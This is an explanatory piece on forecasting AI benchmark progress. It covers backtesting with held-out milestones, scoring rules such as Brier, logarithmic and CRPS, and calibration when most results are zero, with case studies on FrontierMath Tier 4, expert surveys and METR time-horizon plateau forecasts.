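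A success can also reduce rivals' efforts. Once someone has settled a famous conjecture, a second proof earns much less credit, so other developers may stop trying. If the forecaster records those developers' missing results as zeros instead of as untested, one developer's success will seem to make its rivals less capable.

This matters less for official scores on FrontierMath Erdős, because Epoch AI runs the tests and a system can earn credit for a conjecture that another has already solved. But the first solution can affect rivals' later scores if it enters their training data or if Epoch AI excludes the solved conjecture.

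The independence formula could give too low an estimate if competition leads developers to divide up the field. If one works on number theory because another is ahead in combinatorics, for example, one's failure may tend to coincide with the other's success. For four developers at 20% each, the chance of at least one success could then be between 59%, the result under independence, and 80%, the maximum possible. The developers' uneven strengths in mathematics and software might be a mild form of this, but their similar overall growth rates suggest that shared influences are stronger.

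## Testing forecasts on milestones held back from the fit

Several models can fit a sparse record about equally well and still give very different forecasts, so a good fit is weak evidence that a model will forecast well. A better test uses held-out milestones, whose outcomes the forecaster keeps out of the fit and uses only for scoring. When those milestones are in the past, the test is called a backtest.

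### Running a backtest

1. List the milestones, their deadlines and the rules for settling them before looking at how any model does on them.
2. Pick a past cut-off date and keep only the results that were public by then, as they first appeared.
3. Fit every model to those results alone, and write down a probability for each milestone.
4. Move the cut-off forward by a few months, refit and forecast again.
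5. Score all the forecasts, including some simple baselines, with a rule chosen at the start.

Limiting a backtest to what was public at its cut-off is difficult because published scores and ratings can change later. For example, a backtest with a cut-off of 1 January 2026 should use GPT-5 Pro's FrontierMath Tier 4 score from before Epoch AI corrected its grading later that month. A capability rating downloaded today also depends on benchmarks and rival systems that didn't exist at the cut-off, so Pimpale and colleagues recalculated their principal component at each cut-off.

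Setting the cut-off date wrong by a week can make a comparison of forecasts unfair. In December 2024, the website AI Digest was collecting forecasts for 2025 when OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* therefore also ranks the 138 people who forecast before the announcement separately from the 275 who forecast after it.

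The settlement rules have to cover changes to the benchmark. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction market on the best result by the end of 2026, stated in advance that an updated version of comparable difficulty would replace the original. The forecasting website Metaculus asked a similar question, *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, with a deadline of September 2026. It annulled the Tier 4 part and settled the other three benchmarks, so nobody can score those Tier 4 forecasts.

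A common way to test a statistical model is to hold out a random fifth of the rows. When scores rise over time, this means the model is fitted to results from both before and after the ones it has to predict. The best Tier 4 score was 6.25% in July 2025, 12.5% in October, 18.75% in November and 31.25% in January 2026. If only the November score is held out, a straight line between the October and January scores predicts it exactly. A forecaster in October, who had only the first two scores, would have extended the line through them to 14.6% for November, about 4 points too low.

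Choosing test milestones after the outcomes are known can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model gives each of 20 milestones an 80% chance, and only eight happen. People remember the ones that happened, so someone choosing ten test cases later might pick all eight and two that didn't happen. The model then looks perfectly calibrated, although only 40% of the original 20 happened. AI Futures Project recommends registering forecasts in advance, which prevents this. Its staff member in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

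### Three scoring rules

The Brier score and the logarithmic score both apply to yes-or-no milestones. Let pᵢ be the forecast probability of milestone i, and let oᵢ be 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. For N milestones,

Brier score = (1/N)·Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

logarithmic score = −(1/N)·Σ ln(qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, so it equals pᵢ or 1 − pᵢ. Lower is better for both, and both are proper scoring rules.

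The AI Digest survey provides a small real example. Epoch AI reports median forecasts of 60% that OpenAI would raise its risk level for cybersecurity during 2025, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three levels rose. The Brier score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49)/3, or 0.26, and the logarithmic score is 0.72. The medians did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25 and 0.69. But three milestones are very little evidence, because even if the three probabilities were right and the outcomes independent, all three levels would have risen 12% of the time.

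The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare milestones. In the earlier invented comparison at half a year, the Tobit model put the probability of a 10% score at 0.02%, and the hurdle model put it at 1.1%. If the milestone happens, the Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.9996 and 0.978, while the logarithmic scores are 8.5 and 4.5. The logarithmic score therefore better distinguishes models that disagree about small probabilities. However, a single surprise can dominate its average, and a forecast of exactly zero gets an infinite penalty if the milestone happens.

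The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to a forecast of the whole score. If F(x) is the forecast probability of a score of x or less, and y is the actual score, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The result is in percentage points, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error.

CRPS can score a forecast with a lump of probability at zero without special treatment. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of 0% and a 20% chance of 10%. Its CRPS is 0.4 points if the system scores 0% and 6.4 if it scores 10%. A forecast that puts all its probability on 0% gets 0 points in the first case and 10 in the second. If the 20% chance is correct, the first forecast does better on average, with 1.6 points against 2.0. However, the all-zero forecast scores better in every test where no system succeeds, which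 happens 11% of the time with ten independent systems.

The logarithmic score takes more care to apply when the forecast is a whole distribution. A Tobit model gives a positive benchmark score a density, while a count model gives it a probability, and the two aren't comparable. The forecaster should first convert the density to a probability for each possible count. For two conjectures out of 68, that probability is the area under the density between 1.5/68 and 2.5/68.

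### Calibration with a lump at zero

Forecasts are calibrated if milestones given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. When each forecast is a whole distribution, the standard check is to calculate F(y), the probability the forecast gave to results at or below the observed result y. If the forecasts are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

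This check fails on zeros. If a forecast gives an 84% chance of zero, every zero produces a value of exactly 0.84 and no count can produce a lower one, so even a perfect forecast would look badly wrong. The remedy is to replace each of these values with a random number between 0 and 0.84. For a positive count k, the random number should lie between F(k − 1) and F(k), where F(k) is the forecast probability of a count of k or less. The random draws add noise, so they are worth repeating several times.

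When most results are zeros, most of these values say nothing about the sizes of the successes. So it helps to check the two parts separately, as in a hurdle model. The forecaster can compare the number of zeros with the number expected, and then, for continuous positive scores only, check that

(F(y) − F(0)) / (1 − F(0))

spreads evenly between 0 and 1. With two successes, this part of the check has two data points.

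The share of results inside the 90% prediction sets can be high even when a model forecasts rare successes badly. If a model gives each of 20 systems a 95% chance of scoring zero, each prediction set contains only zero. If 19 systems then score zero and one scores 40%, coverage is 95%, even if the model gave a score of 40% almost no probability.

### Simple baselines

A complicated model should at least beat forecasts that take a minute to make.

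- **No change.** The frontier result stays where it is. To get a usable logarithmic score, the forecaster has to allow a small probability of a rise and fix it beforehand.
- **Constant rate.** If a type of milestone has happened k times in a period T, the chance of another within a further period D is 1 − exp(−kD/T). If it has never happened, Laplace's rule of succession gives a starting value.
- **Straight-line trend.** The frontier result continues along a line, on either the percentage or the logit scale.

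The usual summary is the skill score, 1 − (model's score)/(baseline's score), which is zero when the model only matches the baseline. On a sparse benchmark, a forecast of "no change" can be right for months and then badly wrong in one day. A backtest whose cut-offs all fall in the flat stretch will therefore favour that forecast.

### How little ten milestones can prove

Suppose a model gives each of ten independent milestones a 20% chance, so the expected number that happen is two. How many would have to happen before we could reject the forecast as too low?

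| Milestones that happen | Probability if the true chance is 20% | Probability if the true chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 83% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 62% |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 37% |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 17% |

Suppose a forecast gives each of ten independent held-back milestones a 20% chance of being reached. A test at the 5% level would reject the forecast as too low only if five or more were reached. If the true chance were 40%, twice the forecast, the test would detect the error only 37% of the time. Raising the detection rate to 80% takes about 35 milestones.

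Ten milestones are too few to show that a 20% forecast is too high. If the forecast is correct, there is still an 11% chance that none of them happens. The forecaster would need 14 milestones with no successes to get that probability below 5%.

Comparing the forecast directly with a rival doesn't help much. If the true chance is 40%, a rival forecast of 40% has a logarithmic score that is better by an average of 0.105 per milestone. Over ten milestones, the average gain is 1.05, which corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1 in the rival's favour.

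Dependence between milestones weakens the test further. With the common factor from the section on several developers, the milestones all have a 35% chance or all have a 5% chance, with equal probability. The average is still 20%, so the forecast is correct, but five or more of the ten happen 12% of the time. To keep false rejections below 5%, the threshold has to rise to six. If the true chances are instead 55% or 25%, averaging 40%, the test detects the error only 26% of the time.

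Held-back milestones are least independent when they are thresholds on the same benchmark. When Epoch AI replaced the Tier 4 problem set in June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the new version, passing the 50%, 60% and 70% thresholds at once. Counting those as three successes would treat one event as three pieces of evidence.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 as a held-out case

FrontierMath Tier 4 scores were mostly zeros at first. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported 6.3% for o4-mini in July 2025 and zero for most leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1. Fourteen months later, the scores were no longer mostly zeros.

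The table gives the main steps. The last column divides version 1 scores by 0.6 to allow for the faulty problems.

| Date | System | Score | Solved | Version | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | 3 of 48 | 1 | 10% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 | 1 | 21% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 | 1 | 31% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 | 1 | 52% |
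| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 | 1 | 63% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 40% | 19 of 48 | 1 | 66% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 | 2 | 88% |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 40 of 41 | 2 | 98% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 41 of 41 | 2 | 100% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 98% score, and a leaderboard built mainly on Epoch AI's data dates that test to 30 August. The rescaling looks about right, since GPT-5 Pro scored 19.5% when tested on version 2, close to the 21% in the table.

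The next test uses a cut-off of 1 January 2026, when the best score was 19%. The table below extends a line through the July and November records by nine months, to August. These are two-point calculations, not fitted models. The right-hand column uses the error rate that Epoch AI discovered only later.

| Rule | From scores as published | From rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19% | 31% |
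| Straight line in percentages | 47% | 78% |
| Straight line in logits | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Astra's result on the same scale | about 59% | 98% |

On the published scale, the percentage line was too low and the logit line was above the ceiling of about 60%. On the corrected scale, both were too low, though the logit line came within 7 points. Changing the statistical model would not have helped a forecaster discover in January that 40% of the problems were faulty.

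By then, a Tobit model would have had enough positive scores to give a finite trend. Its estimate would have described the typical system, so the forecaster would still have had to simulate how far above that the best system would score. The zeros mostly came from the launch systems, and a model with one constant spread could easily have misestimated the difference between those systems and later ones built for long reasoning.

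The leading new systems were all scoring above zero, so a hurdle model's forecast would have depended mostly on its equation for the size of nonzero scores. Without a trend in that equation, the model would have predicted 2026 scores similar to those of 2025 and given a 90% score an extremely low probability. With a trend, its forecast would have been similar to that of one of the two lines.

Waiting-time models had a more basic problem because no system had reached 30%, 50% or 90% in the six months since launch. If each month counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives all three milestones the same 53% chance of being reached by the end of August. A system reached 30% within weeks. To rank milestones by difficulty when none has been reached, a waiting-time model needs the scores or some other predictor.

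The number of problems solved at least once was more useful over short periods. The nine problems that Epoch AI had counted by October 2025 were 19% of the benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on its own a month later. In the spring, as a trader noted on Manifold, the combined total was 20 problems, or 42%, and GPT-5.5 Pro's best single run reached 40%. These are only two cases, and the total did not predict scores near 100%.

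The capability index gave the best longer-range forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the top rating on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's rating of 166 in September was on course for that. For Tier 4, Cotra forecast whatever score the index implied. For the easier Tiers 1–3, a rating of 169 implied a score of about 85%, which errors in version 1 of the benchmark had made impossible to reach. Claude Fable 5 then scored 87% on the corrected version. The predicted rise in the index held up well, but the conversion from rating to score was right only because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark.

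Manifold's traders gave probabilities for the year's best score, so we can grade those probabilities. The market settles on 31 December, and the calculation below assumes that it settles at 90% or above. The last row is a baseline that gives each of the market's eight ranges the same probability.

| Forecast | Chance of 90% or more | Logarithmic score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
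| Market, 23 February 2026 | 4% | 3.2 | 2.28 |
| Market, 9 May 2026 | 4% | 3.2 | 2.04 |
| Equal chances | 12.5% | 2.1 | 2.19 |

The ranked probability score, the version of the CRPS for ranges, adds up the squared errors at the seven boundaries between them. The traders' forecasts moved towards higher scores between February and May. This improved their ranked probability score but not their logarithmic score, because the probability of the top range stayed at 4%.

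The traders had a worse logarithmic score than someone with no opinion would have had. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because Epoch AI didn't announce the errors that made 90% unattainable until 11 May, two days after the later forecast. Still, the market's rules allowed for an updated benchmark, so a careful trader could have given that possibility more weight.

An earlier Manifold market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, was more accurate. At one point in 2025, it gave a 50% chance that the best score by the end of that year would be between 10% and 20%, and the best score was 19%.

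### How past benchmark forecasts turned out

There appear to be no published Tobit or hurdle forecasts to score, so the available track records are for S-shaped curves and human judgement, mostly on benchmarks with many non-zero scores.

Pimpale and colleagues ran the most systematic backtest, on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They divided the models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and forecast the next, then added that group to the fit and forecast the one after it, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for frontier models, in percentage points.

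| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Chatbot Arena Elo ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two-step method helped when it started from release dates, but the version that started from computation and went through Elo was the worst of the six. The ranking is fragile because each group contained few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. The errors measure only the accuracy of single-number forecasts, not whether the stated uncertainty was right.

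Their real forecasts, published in early 2025 for January 2026, were a harder test. The AI Digest survey asked about the same three benchmarks and two others, and Epoch AI reports the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Outcome at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
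| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 73% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 24% | 40% | – | 41% |

The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues in the table are for well-elicited systems, except on RE-Bench, where they had no data on such systems. They expected a system to first score 1 on RE-Bench, which matches human experts, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A system reached that score about a year earlier than they expected. This was inside the interval, but the interval was so wide that few outcomes could have contradicted the forecast. The comparison is also imperfect because the system's score of 1.13 covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

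On the four percentage benchmarks, the survey medians were off by an average of 10 points, compared with 30 for a forecast of "no change", which gives a skill score of about two thirds. Most of the advantage came from Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was off by 7 points and "no change" by 9.

Four of the five medians were too low. If each median had an even chance of being too low, at least four would be too low 19% of the time, so this alone isn't evidence of a bias towards caution. However, an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs regular surveys of AI experts, also found that domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

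The institute has also asked about a benchmark much more like FrontierMath Erdős. LiveCodeBench Pro Hard is a set of difficult programming problems on which the best systems had scored barely above zero. Each of the top four had solved one problem out of 15, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

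The same comment points out that the four systems had together solved three different problems, or 20%, so the jump to five was smaller than the individual scores suggested. Luck may also have contributed, since a system with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 problems about 5% of the time. Even so, the forecast was clearly wrong, because it put the milestone in 2030 and a system reached it within weeks. The forecast was also based on the kind of record that gives a straight-line fit the least information.

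Something similar happened with METR's time horizons in 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best system would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Cotra's forecasts have erred in both directions, so a fixed adjustment is a risky way to correct for bias. In the 2025 survey she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and still finished third. In January 2026 she forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, about five times the record at the time. Weeks later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she judged her software forecasts much too conservative.

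### A plateau forecast and what followed

The best-known recent forecasting miss came from a curve that fitted its data very well. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading systems. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which implied that growth was already slowing. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

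That comparison favours the S-curve because both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves, and because the S-curve was chosen to minimise squared error in the horizons themselves, while METR had minimised it in the horizons' logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

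The data also stopped early, with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025, as the newest system in the fit. By 14 January 2026, Cotra was citing a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the longest at that point. The paper is dated 9 February but leaves this result out. A stated cut-off date would have made the omission visible.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the forecast first among examples of people wrongly expecting a trend to flatten, and cites a chart of the next system released after the analysis. By the time of *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the longest horizon had reached 12 hours, about two and a half times the January record.

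Astral Codex Ten suggests a baseline for anyone predicting a plateau. If we know nothing about why a trend continues, we can assume it will last about as long again as it already has. The chance that a trend that has lasted for T ends within a further period t is then t/(T + t). For a seven-year trend, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. This is nearly the same as Laplace's rule with years as trials, and it depends just as heavily on when the trend is said to have started.

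Ge and colleagues have not withdrawn the claim. In *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, they still put the turning point in the past and call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The abstract doesn't mention the later horizons.

One fast system counts against the S-curve that Ge and colleagues published, but it doesn't refute every S-curve, since one with a later turning point and a higher ceiling could fit the new result too. They argue that the small data set forced them to test the curves on the same data used to fit them, but 15 systems are enough for a modest backtest. They could have fitted both curves to the ten oldest systems, forecast the eleventh, added it to the data and repeated this up to the fifteenth. Five forecasts would not have settled the question, but they would have tested how well each curve predicts unseen results.
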